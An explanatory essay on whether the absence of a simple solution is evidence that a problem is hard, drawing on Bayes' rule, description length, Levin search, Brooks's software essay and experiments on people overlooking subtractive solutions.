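# Whether the absence of a simple solution is evidence that a problem is hard

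## The argument and the tools for weighing it

People often conclude that a problem must be hard because nobody has found a simple answer to it, reasoning that if there were one, someone would have found it by now. In *Of course it's a difficult problem*, Godin (2020) writes, "All the easy ones are already solved." The argument belongs to epistemology, the study of what people know and have good reason to believe, because it draws a conclusion about the world from a failed search.

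People use this reasoning to decide which problems to work on, what to assume while they work on something else, and when to give up. Trusting it too much or too little does harm. Chemistry World's *Dismissing ideas that were ‘not invented here’ is like walking past a $100 bill* complains that chemists miss good ideas when they assume that any good idea would already be in use. Cook (2024) warns in *Maybe Copernicus isn’t coming* that a scientist who hunts for a simpler model that does not exist wastes time.

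Mathematics, computing and the theory of value offer cases for testing the argument. In the theory of value, the claim is that nobody can reduce human values to a single principle or source.

### The two steps

The best-known form of the reasoning is a joke about economists. In the telling of Olson (1996), in *Big Bills Left on the Sidewalk*, an assistant professor reaches down for a $100 bill and his senior colleague stops him: if the bill were real, someone would have picked it up already. The joke contains a single inference, from "nobody has taken it" to "it is not there". The argument about problems needs another inference on top of that. Written out, it goes:

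1. Nobody has found a simple solution to this problem, so no simple solution exists.
2. No simple solution exists, so the problem is hard.

Here, a simple solution is an answer that someone can state briefly, and a hard problem is one that takes a lot of some resource to solve, such as search effort or computing time. Either step of the argument can be wrong even if the other is right.

Putting wheels on a suitcase is a simple way to get heavy bags through an airport, but a traveller in 1965 who saw everyone lugging suitcases by the handle could have concluded that no simple solution existed. Hagley Museum and Library's *Unpacking the Baggage Behind America's Slow Acceptance of the Wheeled Suitcase* (2024) shows that inventors were trying out wheels on trunks in the first half of the nineteenth century, although many people still believe that nobody thought of the idea until the early 1970s.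 In 1867 Louis Ransom, a painter, patented a trunk that its owner could roll along the ground. A few patents for wheeled suitcases followed once air travel grew, but hardly any of these products reached the shops. Bernard Sadow's suitcase of 1972 was the first to attract wide interest.

So the traveller's inference from "none found" to "none exists" fails, partly because its premise is false. He had not heard of a solution, but that doesn't mean nobody had found one.

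Now change the story. Suppose that wheels small enough for a suitcase always broke, and that no other brief answer would have served. In that world no simple solution exists, and it still doesn't follow that the problem is hard. Airports of the period had porters and luggage carts, and plenty of travellers saw no need for anything else. The full answer to "how do the bags get to the plane?" would be a long list of ordinary arrangements, and nobody would need much effort to find or use any of them. (If "hard" meant only "has a long answer", the step would be true by definition, and also not very interesting.)

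A solution that can be stated in a few words, such as putting wheels on a suitcase, can still take a lot of work to carry out. Sadow's bag was top-heavy and hard to turn. Suitcases didn't roll well until Robert Plath, an airline pilot, moved the wheels to the short side and added a telescoping handle, a design he patented in 1991.

Olson told his joke to disagree with the senior professor. Incomes per head in the richest countries were more than twenty times those in the poorest, and he asked whether the poor countries simply lacked land, capital, skills or technology. He concluded that shortages of these explain only a small part of the gap. On technology, for instance, he calculated that foreign owners of productive knowledge had captured less than a fiftieth of the gains from South Korea's rapid growth in the 1970s, so the knowledge was available at a modest price. Olson attributed most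 of the gap to bad policies and institutions, which means that enormous, visible gains remain uncollected. This is strong evidence against the belief that people pick up every available gain. It is weaker evidence against the belief that people find every simple answer, because no one can collect these gains alone. Collecting them takes cooperation, and individual cleverness does not create the incentives to cooperate.

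### Bayes' rule in odds form

At best, each step uses evidence to make its conclusion more probable without proving it, and the standard tool for measuring such changes is Bayes' rule. In this rule, the prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before seeing some evidence, and the posterior is the probability she gives to it afterwards. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false.

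The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a racehorse at 7-to-5 to win, in the example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), has a 7/12 chance of winning. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) illustrates the rule with a medical test. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. The test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, which makes the likelihood ratio of a positive result 90/30, or 3. Multiplying the prior odds by 3 gives posterior odds of 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%.

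Counting patients gives the same odds as the formula. Of 100 patients, 20 are sick and 18 of them test positive; 80 are healthy and 24 of them test positive. The odds that a patient who tests positive is sick are therefore 18 to 24, or 3 to 4. The strength of a positive test as evidence depends on how the 90% rate among the sick compares with the 30% rate among the healthy.

To apply the rule to the step from "none found" to "none exists", let the claim be that no simple solution exists and the evidence be that nobody has found one. The top half of the likelihood ratio is then 1, because nobody can find a solution that doesn't exist (leaving aside people who wrongly think they have). The bottom half is the probability that everyone would have missed a simple solution if there were one, which is harder to determine. According to the encyclopedia entry, people with very different priors can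 still agree about likelihoods when they know a relevant frequency or when the claim logically implies the evidence. The second condition settles the top half. The bottom half usually has no known frequency, because nobody keeps a record of simple solutions that everyone has overlooked. People who disagree about whether a failed search shows anything mostly disagree about that probability.

### Why a failed search counts for something

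A failed search is always some evidence that there is nothing to find, provided that the search could have succeeded. The chance of finding nothing is 100% if no simple solution exists, and below 100% if one exists and might have been found. The likelihood ratio is therefore above 1, so anyone who was not already certain either way must raise their odds that no simple solution exists.

The same conclusion follows from a more general principle, which Yudkowsky (2007) calls *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Write H for a claim and E for a possible observation. Then

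P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

In words, the prior is the average of the posteriors a person might end up with, weighted by how likely she is to end up with each. In the medical test, a positive result comes up for 42 patients in 100 and raises the probability of sickness from 20% to 43%. A negative result comes up for the other 58 and lowers it to about 3%. The weighted average of the two posteriors is 20%, the doctor's prior. An average lies between the values it averages, so if E would raise her estimate, not-E must lower it.

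So if finding a simple solution would lower someone's estimate of how hard a problem is, not finding one must raise it.

The balance applies to the size of the changes as well as their direction. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a problem has a simple solution, and that a year's work would have a 10% chance of finding it if it exists (the detection probability of her search). Her overall chance of success is 5%, and success would raise her confidence that a simple solution exists from 50% to 100%. Her chance of failure is 95%, and failure should lower her confidence only slightly, to about 47%. When each change is weighted by its probability, the two cancel exactly.

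Her estimate of difficulty should move even less. Suppose she thinks that 80% of problems without a simple solution are hard, and 30% of problems with one. Before the year began, her probability that this problem is hard was 55%. If the failure bears on difficulty only by making a simple solution less likely, that probability rises to a little over 56%. The chance that no simple solution exists rose by 2.6 percentage points, and the chance that the problem is hard rose by half that. This reduction is easy to miss when someone states the argument as a single step.

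The principle also rules out the common cheat of counting both an outcome and its absence as evidence for the same claim. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of Earl Warren, later governor of California, who testified in 1942 in favour of action against Japanese-Americans. When a questioner pointed out that there had been no sabotage, Warren replied that this was the most ominous sign of all, since it suggested that saboteurs were waiting for the right moment. But he would surely have taken actual sabotage as proof of a conspiracy too. The equivalent mistake about problems is to say that a problem must be hard because nobody has a simple answer, and then, when someone offers one, to say that only a very hard problem could tempt people into such naive answers.

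Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay defended Warren, with some justification, by distinguishing three possibilities: no saboteurs, scattered saboteurs, and a disciplined organisation under orders to wait. The absence of sabotage favours a disciplined organisation over scattered saboteurs, but it favours no saboteurs at least as much. Whether an organisation becomes more probable therefore depends on how probable each possibility was to begin with. Failed searches for a simple solution can work in the same way. They may favour a well-hidden simple solution over one in plain view, but favour there being no simple solution over both.

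### How much it counts

The likelihood ratio can be anything from barely above 1 to enormous. *Zvi's Law of No Evidence* separates two meanings of "there is no evidence of Bigfoot". It can mean that explorers looked for the creature and found nothing, which is a reason to doubt that it exists, or that nobody ever looked, in which case the lack of sightings is no reason for doubt. Likewise, people say "nobody has found a simple solution" both about problems that thousands have attacked and about problems that nobody has tried to solve.

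*The problem*, an online essay about two famous open questions, raises a more basic objection. The Collatz conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The P versus NP question asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Experts regard both as far out of reach, usually because many brilliant people have tried and failed. The essay objects that past failure predicts future failure only with the help of some model or prior, and that the reasoning is circular if "hard" just means that people have tried and failed.

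Both complaints are fair, and both can be answered. If "hard" means that a problem needs a great deal of search effort or a very long proof, then failed attempts are evidence that it is hard, not the definition of hardness, so the argument is not circular. Providing a model means providing the numbers that Bayes' rule takes as inputs. One commenter thought no special model was necessary, because anyone who sees a coin land heads a hundred times in a row can predict the next thirty flips. The essayist replied that we have watched many other coins land heads for a long time and then come up tails, meaning that other problems resisted everyone for years until somebody solved them. The prior has to include that record, even when there is a long run of failures on the problem in question.

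*Money On The Ground* (Alexander, 2014) defends the economist in the old joke by comparing two cases. If someone has just dropped a bill, you might well be the first person to notice it. If the bill has been lying in the middle of Times Square for a week, you should suspect that somebody has painted it on the pavement. Nobody has picked up the bill in either case, but that is much stronger evidence of a fake in the second. Suppose, for illustration, that a real bill has a 99% chance of surviving the first ten seconds and a one in ten thousand chance of surviving a week in Times Square. The likelihood ratio in favour of a fake is then about 1.01 after ten seconds and about 10,000 after the week.

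One of Alexander's readers raised a possibility that undermines even the Times Square figure. Everyone may have been so sure the money was fake that nobody ever bent down to check. Another reader said he had done much the same with an idea for a touch device that works by electrical vibration. He thought of it in sixth grade but dropped it because he assumed real scientists must already be working on it. Decades after the parts first went on sale, he knew of only one other person who was interested.

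## What "simple" and "hard" can mean

Even if we know that a problem has no simple solution, whether it follows that the problem is hard depends on what "simple" and "hard" mean.

A solution can be simple in at least four ways. It can be short to state, easy to find, easy to check or easy to carry out. People confuse these properties because they often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

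### Four properties that come apart

A solution can be short and still take decades to find. In the early 1990s, the computer scientists Nisan and Szegedy posed the sensitivity conjecture, about functions that take a string of yes-or-no inputs and return a single yes or no. A function's sensitivity is the largest number of inputs, for any one string, that would each change the answer if flipped alone. Block sensitivity counts non-overlapping groups of inputs instead of single inputs. The conjecture was that block sensitivity never exceeds some fixed power of sensitivity.

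*Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture* (Huang, 2019) proved the conjecture by solving a puzzle about cubes, which Gotsman and Linial had connected to it in 1992. An ordinary cube has eight corners, and you can choose four of them so that no two share an edge. If you choose any five, at least one of them has two of the others as neighbours. Huang proved that in n dimensions, if you choose one more than half of the corners, some chosen corner has at least √n chosen neighbours. In 10,000 dimensions that means at least 100 neighbours, while the best earlier result, from 1988, guaranteed about 7.

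Huang's proof starts from a table with one row and one column for each corner. The entry is 1 or −1 where two corners share an edge, and 0 everywhere else. He chooses the signs so that multiplying the table by itself gives n along the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Every eigenvalue of the table (a factor by which it stretches certain vectors) is therefore √n or −√n, and half of them are √n. He then deletes the rows and columns of the unchosen corners. By a standard theorem of Cauchy's, the largest eigenvalue of what remains is at least √n. No eigenvalue of such a table can exceed the largest number of non-zero entries in any one row, so some chosen corner has at least √n chosen neighbours.

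Huang's paper proving the sensitivity conjecture fills only seven pages of the *Annals of Mathematics*, going by the page numbers in *On the resolution of the sensitivity conjecture* (2019). It followed what Huang calls "numerous attempts for almost thirty years". The problem was hard in the sense that a solution took a lot of effort to find, although a short one existed all along.

A telephone directory is the opposite case. A list of everyone's number in a city may run to half a million entries, and no brief rule generates them, yet a clerk with the phone company's records can produce the list by copying. If "hard" means that a problem takes ingenuity or a long search, this problem is easy even though it has no short solution, so it is a counterexample to the second step.

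Factorisation shows that a solution can be easy to check but seem hard to find. One multiplication is enough to confirm that 8,616,460,799 is 89,681 times 96,079, but finding those factors by trying one prime after another means going through more than eight thousand primes. Sheffield (2023), in *the best algorithm ever*, notes that computers can check a proposed list of prime factors efficiently, but nobody knows whether they can find one efficiently. Factorisation therefore seems hard to solve but has not been proved hard, and P versus NP is the general form of the same question.

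Finally, a plan can be short, obvious and certain to succeed, but take far too much work to carry out. For example, you could recover a ring dropped in a lake by draining the lake. A more extreme case from mathematics concerns the 6,561 lists of eight digits in which every digit is 0, 1 or 2. The problem is to find the largest collection of these lists with no three in arithmetic progression (counting 0 as the number after 2). A very short program could find the answer by examining every possible collection, but there are more than 10^1975 of them.

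### Description length

The standard measure of shortness is description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity. The description length of an object is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, writes the definition as

K_U(y) = the smallest length of x such that U(x) = y

where U is the computer that runs the program x and y is the object. A million zeros have a short description, because a one-line program prints them. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself.

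Most objects, like the coin flips, have no short description. There are 2^100 strings of 100 bits but fewer than 2^90 programs shorter than 90 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits. The lack of a short description is therefore little evidence of how hard an object is to produce, since flipping a coin 100 times will almost always produce a string without one.

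Description length depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a constant. Suppose that a program of c bits lets computer U run anything written for computer V. Then anything with a description of m bits on V has one of at most m + c bits on U, and c is the same for every object. A translator of 10,000 bits adds at most 1% to a description of a million bits, but it could add 200 times the original length to a description of fifty bits. Hernández-Orallo therefore calls the measure stable only where its values are not very small. This is a problem for arguments about simple solutions, because their values are small. Even Huang's proof is short only for readers who already know about eigenvalues and the 1992 theorem, and proving everything from the beginning would take a much longer text.

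No program can compute description length in general. If one could, you could use it to write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose description length is over a million bits. If the second program is itself shorter than a million bits, it describes that string in under a million bits, which is a contradiction. (If it is longer, a larger number works in place of the million.) You can prove that an object has a short description by producing one, but no general method will confirm that you have found the shortest.

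The length of a solution is also different from the complexity of the problem. Hernández-Orallo points out that very complex environments can have very simple acceptable policies. For example, a person can get through a maze with a million turns by keeping one hand on the wall, provided that all the walls connect.

### Searching every short program

In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a method that connects length with search effort. It works for any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The idea is to run all programs, giving shorter ones more time, and to check whatever they produce. Some programs never stop, so the searcher can't wait for one to finish before starting the next. Instead she works in phases:

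1. In phase k, she runs every program of up to k bits. A program of L bits runs for 2^(k−L) steps, which have to cover checking its output as well.
2. If any output passes the check, she stops.
3. If none does, she moves to phase k+1, which doubles the time for each program and admits programs one bit longer.

Levin's version uses programs none of which is the beginning of another, so phase k takes at most 2^k steps in total. A program of L bits that solves the problem in t steps succeeds once 2^(k−L) reaches t. The search therefore finds it within on the order of 2^L × t steps.

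For example, suppose a 20-bit program solves the problem in 1,000 steps. It succeeds in phase 30, and the phases through 30 take at most about two billion steps in total, or two seconds on a machine that performs a billion steps a second. Every extra bit doubles the time, so if the program has 60 bits and is just as fast, it succeeds in phase 70, and the same machine may need about 75,000 years.

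Now suppose the searcher gives up after phase 50, which takes her machine at most 26 days. Her failure proves that no 20-bit program solves the problem within about a billion steps, and that no 40-bit program does so within about a thousand. She hasn't ruled out a 20-bit program that runs for a trillion steps, or a very fast 55-bit program. Her detection probability was 100% within the limits of her search, but those limits are narrow, since fifty bits is roughly the space six typed letters take up. According to Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, nobody can reduce this exponential dependence on program length to a polynomial one unless P equals NP.

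Levin's method is a short program, and on any problem of this kind it is at most a constant factor slower than the best possible program. So people have had a short method for factorisation since 1973, and if a fast one exists, Levin's is also fast by the usual theoretical standard, which ignores constants. But if the best program is 1,000 bits long, the constant is on the order of 2^1000. Someone who says that factorisation has no simple solution therefore presumably means that no method is both short and fast in practice, since a short method already exists.

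Levin, in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, combines the two requirements by adding a program's length to the logarithm of its running time. His search tries candidates in order of this sum, and he remarks that shorter proofs may be much harder to find than longer ones. Unlike plain description length, the sum is computable. It also applies to a single question, such as how hard it is to find a short proof of Fermat's theorem.

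Mathematicians try what looks promising, borrow from neighbouring subjects and skip almost everything else. This lets them find proofs that no exhaustive search could reach in the lifetime of the universe. Levin suspects that human brains have some efficient and fairly universal way of guessing, though he calls this "just a feeling". But when mathematicians fail to find a proof, they have no list of the proofs they have ruled out. Almost thirty years of attempts on the sensitivity conjecture missed a proof of a few pages, and nobody could have said beforehand which proofs of that length remained untried.

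There is some evidence that Levin's measure tracks what people find difficult. In the C-test, an intelligence test, people continue series of letters, and each series is rated using the measure. "a, d, g, j" is rated 9, and "c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d" is rated 14. Hernández-Orallo reports that in preliminary experiments people's performance correlated with these ratings. But people can only find the answers to these puzzles by working out the rule behind each series, and the rules are very short. The result gives little reason to expect the measure to track difficulty when someone can look up the answer, or when the solution takes seven pages.

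### Essential and accidental difficulty

Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, made a famous argument about software that resembles the second step. He predicted that no single development in technology or management would, by itself, bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. His explanation distinguished essential difficulties, which belong to the nature of software, from accidental ones, which come from how it is currently produced and could go away. In writing a payroll program, working out how overtime, tax and sick leave interact is an essential difficulty, while expressing the result in machine instructions is an accidental one that programming languages had largely removed. Brooks wrote that most observers credited those languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity.

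Brooks then went from observing that no silver bullets were in view to claiming that "the very nature of software makes it unlikely that there will be any". The observation alone was not enough to support that claim, but he gave two further reasons, one of which is arithmetic. If accidental work is a fraction a of all effort, removing all of it multiplies productivity by 1/(1−a). Removing half of the work doubles productivity, and a tenfold gain requires removing nine-tenths. Brooks doubted that close to nine-tenths of the work was still accidental.

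His other reason is that the essential part won't shrink. A physicist can hope to find unifying principles beneath the complexity she studies, but a programmer can't. Much of a program's complexity comes from having to fit institutions and other systems that different people designed in different ways. He is in effect claiming that even the shortest description of a large program's specification is long. The claim is plausible, and his explanation of why the details are arbitrary supports it better than a failure to find a shortcut would.

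The arithmetic is correct, but Brooks gave no measurement of the share, and the formula limits only the gain from removing accidental work. To conclude that software will always be hard to produce, he also needs the premise that someone must work out the essential details afresh each time. He gave a good reply to that premise in the same essay, where he pointed out that n users sharing a program in effect multiply its developers' productivity by n, so ten users would be enough for a tenfold gain.

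Payroll software shows how this happened. In the 1950s and 1960s, study after study found that firms would not use ready-made payroll packages because their requirements were too specialised. By the 1980s such packages were in wide use. Brooks credited cheaper computers, since he thought neither the packages nor business needs had changed much in ways that would explain this. A firm that paid $2 million for a machine in 1960 felt able to spend another $250,000 on its own payroll program, but a firm with a $50,000 machine could not, so it changed its payroll procedures to suit the package. The specification that firms had once insisted on was as long as ever, but they now accepted a different solution.

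Brooks could answer that he himself recommended buying software as a way to attack the essential difficulty, and that a mass market is a long-run trend, not a single invention. These points defend his forecast, but not the inference that a long specification makes labour unavoidable.

Parts of the essay do rely on the ideas available in 1986. Brooks found it "hard even to imagine" how computers could generate ordinary programs from a statement of the problem, as they already did for sorting. He also described spreadsheets and simple database systems as obvious in retrospect but late to appear, so his own field had recently overlooked a simple and powerful idea for years. In a preface to his scanned copy of the essay, Brad Cox wrote that he had founded a company on his disagreement with its main conclusion.

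### Whether finding proofs is inherently difficult

A more rigorous case for inherent difficulty starts from theorems. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, argue that settling open questions in mathematics will remain difficult for computers for essentially the same reason that it is difficult for people. Their argument has three premises:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and the theory of computation accurately measures how difficult it is.
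2. By that measure, deciding whether a given statement follows from a set of axioms is extremely difficult.
3. If a problem is that difficult, no computer that people can build and use will be able to solve arbitrary instances of it.

They conclude that AI will not substantially reduce the difficulty.

Proofs support the second premise. If a consistent set of axioms covers basic arithmetic, as all the usual ones do, no program can take an arbitrary statement and correctly report whether it follows from them. Such programs do exist for arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, but Fischer and Rabin showed in 1974 that every one of them needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps for some statements of length n, where c is a fixed positive number. If c were one tenth, a statement of a hundred symbols could need more than 2^1024 steps.

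The argument relies on theorems, not on the fact that nobody has found a method. Its weak point is the second half of the first premise. The theorems concern a method that works for every statement, while mathematicians care about particular statements, any of which might have a short proof. Dean and Naibo take this objection seriously and compare it with testing whether a number is prime, which has long been easier for numbers one less than a power of two than for numbers in general. The questions mathematicians choose to ask could likewise be easier than the general case, or harder.

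So they also look at cases in which computers settled open questions. One was the Robbins problem, whether three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In the 1990s William McCune's program EQP completed the solution with a 13-line derivation. After weeks of unsuccessful runs, the program found it in eight days, making more than 2.6 million attempts at rewriting equations. Like Huang's proof, the derivation is short but was hard to find.

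Another problem was solved with a very long proof. Heule and colleagues proved in 2016 that if you colour the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 with two colours, some three numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c² must share a colour. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured so that this doesn't happen. The proof takes up more than 200 terabytes, so no person could read it, but a computer can check it.

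Dean and Naibo argue that these successes, along with a 2024 result on the digit-list puzzle above that used a language model, came from brute force, in which a program generates candidates and tests them. They add that the results all had a convenient logical form, since each says that some object exists and a search can confirm this by finding it. Many famous conjectures have a different form. The twin prime conjecture, for instance, says that beyond every number there is a pair of primes that differ by two, and no single example could prove that.

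They acknowledge that this contrast is less sharp than it looks, because a search can also find proofs, and brute force could in principle prove any statement that has a proof. They reply that the practical obstacles are considerable, and that new concepts and methods from other fields, rather than enumeration, have typically resolved long-standing questions.

They wrote in 2024 that they knew of no high-profile open question whose resolution could reasonably be credited to computing technology, and that the first such case, if it ever came, might be a long way off. Later AI results are direct evidence about both statements, and about their expectation that successes will keep coming from brute force on statements of the convenient kind. If AI systems regularly settled questions that mathematicians had chosen for their importance, this would also be evidence against the first premise, because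 the general case would then be a poor guide to the questions people ask, but no AI proof could overturn the theorems behind the second premise.

### From length to difficulty

If no short solution exists, the problem is by definition hard in the sense of description length. Showing that it is hard in any other sense requires a further premise about how people will get the answer. For someone using Levin's search, each extra bit doubles the time, so a longer solution takes more effort to find. For the clerk with the phone company's records, extra length adds only copying time. The usual unstated premise is that nobody already has the details in a form others can use. This was true of payroll software in 1960 but false by the 1980s. Someone who thinks human values have no short statement would have to defend this premise separately before calling them hard to specify in practice.

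## When a failed search shows that there is nothing to find

How strongly a failed search suggests that no simple solution exists depends on the search's detection probability, the chance that it would have found a solution if there were one. Failing to find lost keys after ten minutes in a tidy room is a good reason to think they aren't there, but failing to find them after ten minutes on a beach is hardly any reason, because the search would probably have missed them anyway.

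Call the detection probability d. Failure is certain if there is no simple solution and has probability 1 − d if there is one, so the likelihood ratio in favour of "no simple solution exists" is

1 / (probability of failing although a simple solution exists) = 1 / (1 − d)

For someone who starts out thinking that a simple solution is as likely as not, a failed search has these effects:

| Detection probability | Likelihood ratio | Remaining probability that a simple solution exists |
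|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 47% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% |
| 90% | 10 | 9% |
| 99% | 100 | 1% |

Errors in estimating the detection probability matter most when it is close to 100%. A researcher who puts it at 99% when it was really 90% overstates her evidence tenfold, while mistaking 10% for 19% would make almost no difference. To draw a strong conclusion, she therefore needs to know how often searches like hers miss something, which is hard to learn because she is unlikely to hear about the misses.

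The prior matters as well. If you let yourself into your flat an hour ago, you might be 99% sure that your keys are inside. If you then fail to find them in a search that would find keys in the flat nine times out of ten, you should still be 91% sure that they are there.

### Arguments from ignorance

Scientists often draw conclusions from negative results, although logicians since John Locke have treated "nobody has shown that it is so, therefore it is not so" as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argued in *A bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that some arguments from ignorance have the same structure as ordinary inductive reasoning, and that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. Hahn and Oaksford (2007) extended the idea to other supposed fallacies, including begging the question, in *The rationality of informal argumentation*.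 They held that arguments of the same form can be strong or weak depending on their content.

When no test has shown a drug to be toxic, that is good evidence that it is safe, provided the tests are reliable. For example, if the tests catch 95% of toxic drugs and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones, a clean result has a probability of 90% for a safe drug and 5% for a toxic one, which is a likelihood ratio of 18. The lack of a proof that ghosts don't exist is almost no evidence that they do, because such a proof would be about as hard to find either way, and so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

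The drug tests also raise false alarms, which the formula 1/(1 − d) leaves out. False alarms matter little when a solution is easy to check, as the factors of a large number are, but they matter more for a proposed cure for unemployment. Economists can disagree for decades about whether such a cure works, and therefore about whether anyone has found a simple solution.

The records must also be complete, a condition that writers on these arguments call epistemic closure. If a train isn't in the timetable, you can conclude that it doesn't run, because the railway lists all its trains. A traveller in 1965 had no such list of luggage designs and had never seen the existing patents for wheeled suitcases.

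In 2009 the philosopher Elliott Sober used probabilities to examine how missing fossils bear on the hypothesis that different species share an ancestor. Fossils rarely form, and people find few of them. If palaeontologists had a 2% chance of finding a particular intermediate form that really lived, their failure to find it would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.02 against its existence, whereas finding it would prove that it existed. The same may be true of unsystematic searches for a short proof, where finding one would show that it exists but failing to find one would be very weak evidence that none does.

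In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence*, Brewer objects to what he calls the Probabilistic View, which holds that failing to find something counts as evidence when people had strong reason to expect to find it. Scientists who study the distant past seldom expect a find, but they appeal to absences anyway. Brewer argues instead that these appeals are warranted because they give researchers a scaffold for investigating auxiliary hypotheses.

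His objection works against a view that sets a threshold, but 1/(1 − d) has none, so the failure of a search with a small chance of success is still slight evidence. His proposal is more useful as advice. Someone who provisionally accepts that no simple solution exists can ask what would have to be true for everyone to have missed one, such as a gap in their methods, and then investigate that.

### Attempts that fail together

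Suppose there is a 50% chance that a simple solution exists, and 20 people look for it, each with a 10% chance of finding it if it exists. If their attempts are independent, the chance that all 20 miss an existing solution is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Twenty failures are therefore a little over 8 times as likely if no simple solution exists, and they lower the probability that one exists from 50% to about 11%.

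Now suppose there is an even chance that all 20 people share an assumption that hides the solution. They might all take it for granted, for example, that the answer must be a formula, when it is really a procedure. If they share the assumption, they are certain to fail. If they don't, they miss the solution 12% of the time, as before. The overall chance of missing it is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.56

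and the posterior is 0.56/1.56, or about 36%.

More attempts of this kind add little evidence. Even if a million people tried, the chance that they would all miss an existing solution would be at least 50%, because that is the chance that the assumption keeps them all from seeing it. The likelihood ratio therefore stays below 2, and the probability that a simple solution exists stays above one third. In general, if a shared assumption has a chance s of keeping everyone from seeing the solution, the likelihood ratio stays below 1/s however many people try.

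Failures also change where it makes sense to look. After 20 of them, if a simple solution exists, there is an 89% chance that the shared assumption has kept the attempts from finding it. A 21st attempt of the old kind has about a 0.4% chance of success. An attempt that drops the assumption has about a 3.6% chance, if it has the usual 10% chance of finding a solution that exists. Twenty failures of this new kind would lower the probability that a simple solution exists from 36% to about 6%, while twenty more of the old kind would barely change it.

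All of this assumes that each attempt has a 10% chance of finding a short solution if one exists, but the chance would be much lower if the solution were hard to find. The even chance that the attempts share an assumption is also invented, and in real cases people have to judge it from how similar the attempts were. Computer scientists have long failed to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that every algorithm for a certain basic logic problem takes exponentially long. Their failures may be correlated, since they used a shared set of techniques.

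### People who miss simple solutions

Psychologists can measure detection probabilities directly by setting problems whose simple solutions they already know. Gabrielle Adams and Benjamin Converse of the University of Virginia and their colleagues did this in a 2021 *Nature* study. According to Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*, they gave 1,585 people eight puzzles and problems that allowed either adding or removing things. In one, people shaded or erased squares on a grid to make a pattern symmetrical. Of the 94 who completed it, 73 added squares, 18 removed squares and 3 kept the number the same.

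Someone who adds squares when removing them would work equally well hasn't missed a better solution. A Lego experiment with 197 people was a better test. A roof rested on a single block at one corner of a pillar, above a figurine, and participants could earn a dollar by making it stable. Each piece they added cost 10 cents. The cheapest solution was to remove the block and rest the roof directly on the pillar, but only 40 of 98 people did so. The researchers told the other 99 that removing pieces was free, and 60 of them removed the block.

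The reminder told people nothing new. University of Virginia's *When It Comes to Problem-Solving, New UVA Study Finds That Less Is More* reports that people in both groups knew removal was free when the researchers quizzed them. The most likely explanation is that many people in the group without the reminder never thought of removing anything. If the reminder helped only people who would otherwise have missed the solution, it led about a third of them to find it.

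Later studies support a weaker version of the finding. FORRT's *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication as successful. In that replication, Fillon and colleagues (2022) collected 1,155 ideas for adding something and 297 for taking something away.

Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024), in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, had more mixed results with 58 adults in Sweden and the United States and 58 Swedish children aged nine and ten. They suspected that the original instructions favoured adding by mentioning it first, but found no difference when they varied the order. On neutral grid patterns, adults added and removed squares about equally often. In the Lego task, solutions that only removed bricks were clearly rarer than all the others combined, and most of the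 people who found them were Swedish. With so few participants, a search for differences has only a modest chance of detecting one that exists.

Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction on additive and subtractive solution strategies*, tested what people do when removing things takes less work than adding them. In two preregistered studies, 588 and 751 people made a grid symmetrical or edited a summary. Overall, 57% of people in the first study and 54% in the second chose to add. When removal took less work, between 29% and 50% chose to add, depending on the experiment. So at least half of the participants took the shorter route in those cases, and the bias toward adding is smaller than the original grid result suggests.

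Uhler and colleagues also gave the tasks to GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, and 96% of its answers added something. Newer models may behave differently. But if many researchers rely on the same model for ideas, a bias this strong would be another reason their attempts might all miss the same solution.

Older experiments studied people who already had a method that worked. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked volunteers to measure water with three jars. In an example from *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014), the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. You can fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice. The volunteers solved a series of problems with this method. Then they were given one that also had a shortcut, such as getting 20 units from jars of 23, 49 and 3, which you can do by filling the first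 jar and pouring off 3. Most of them kept using the old method.

In the last problem, the recipe failed and only the shortcut worked. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet recount in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* that many volunteers said this problem had no solution. A control group who saw only the last problem solved it quickly. The volunteers had concluded that no solution existed because they couldn't find one, but their earlier successes with the recipe had made them less likely to find it.

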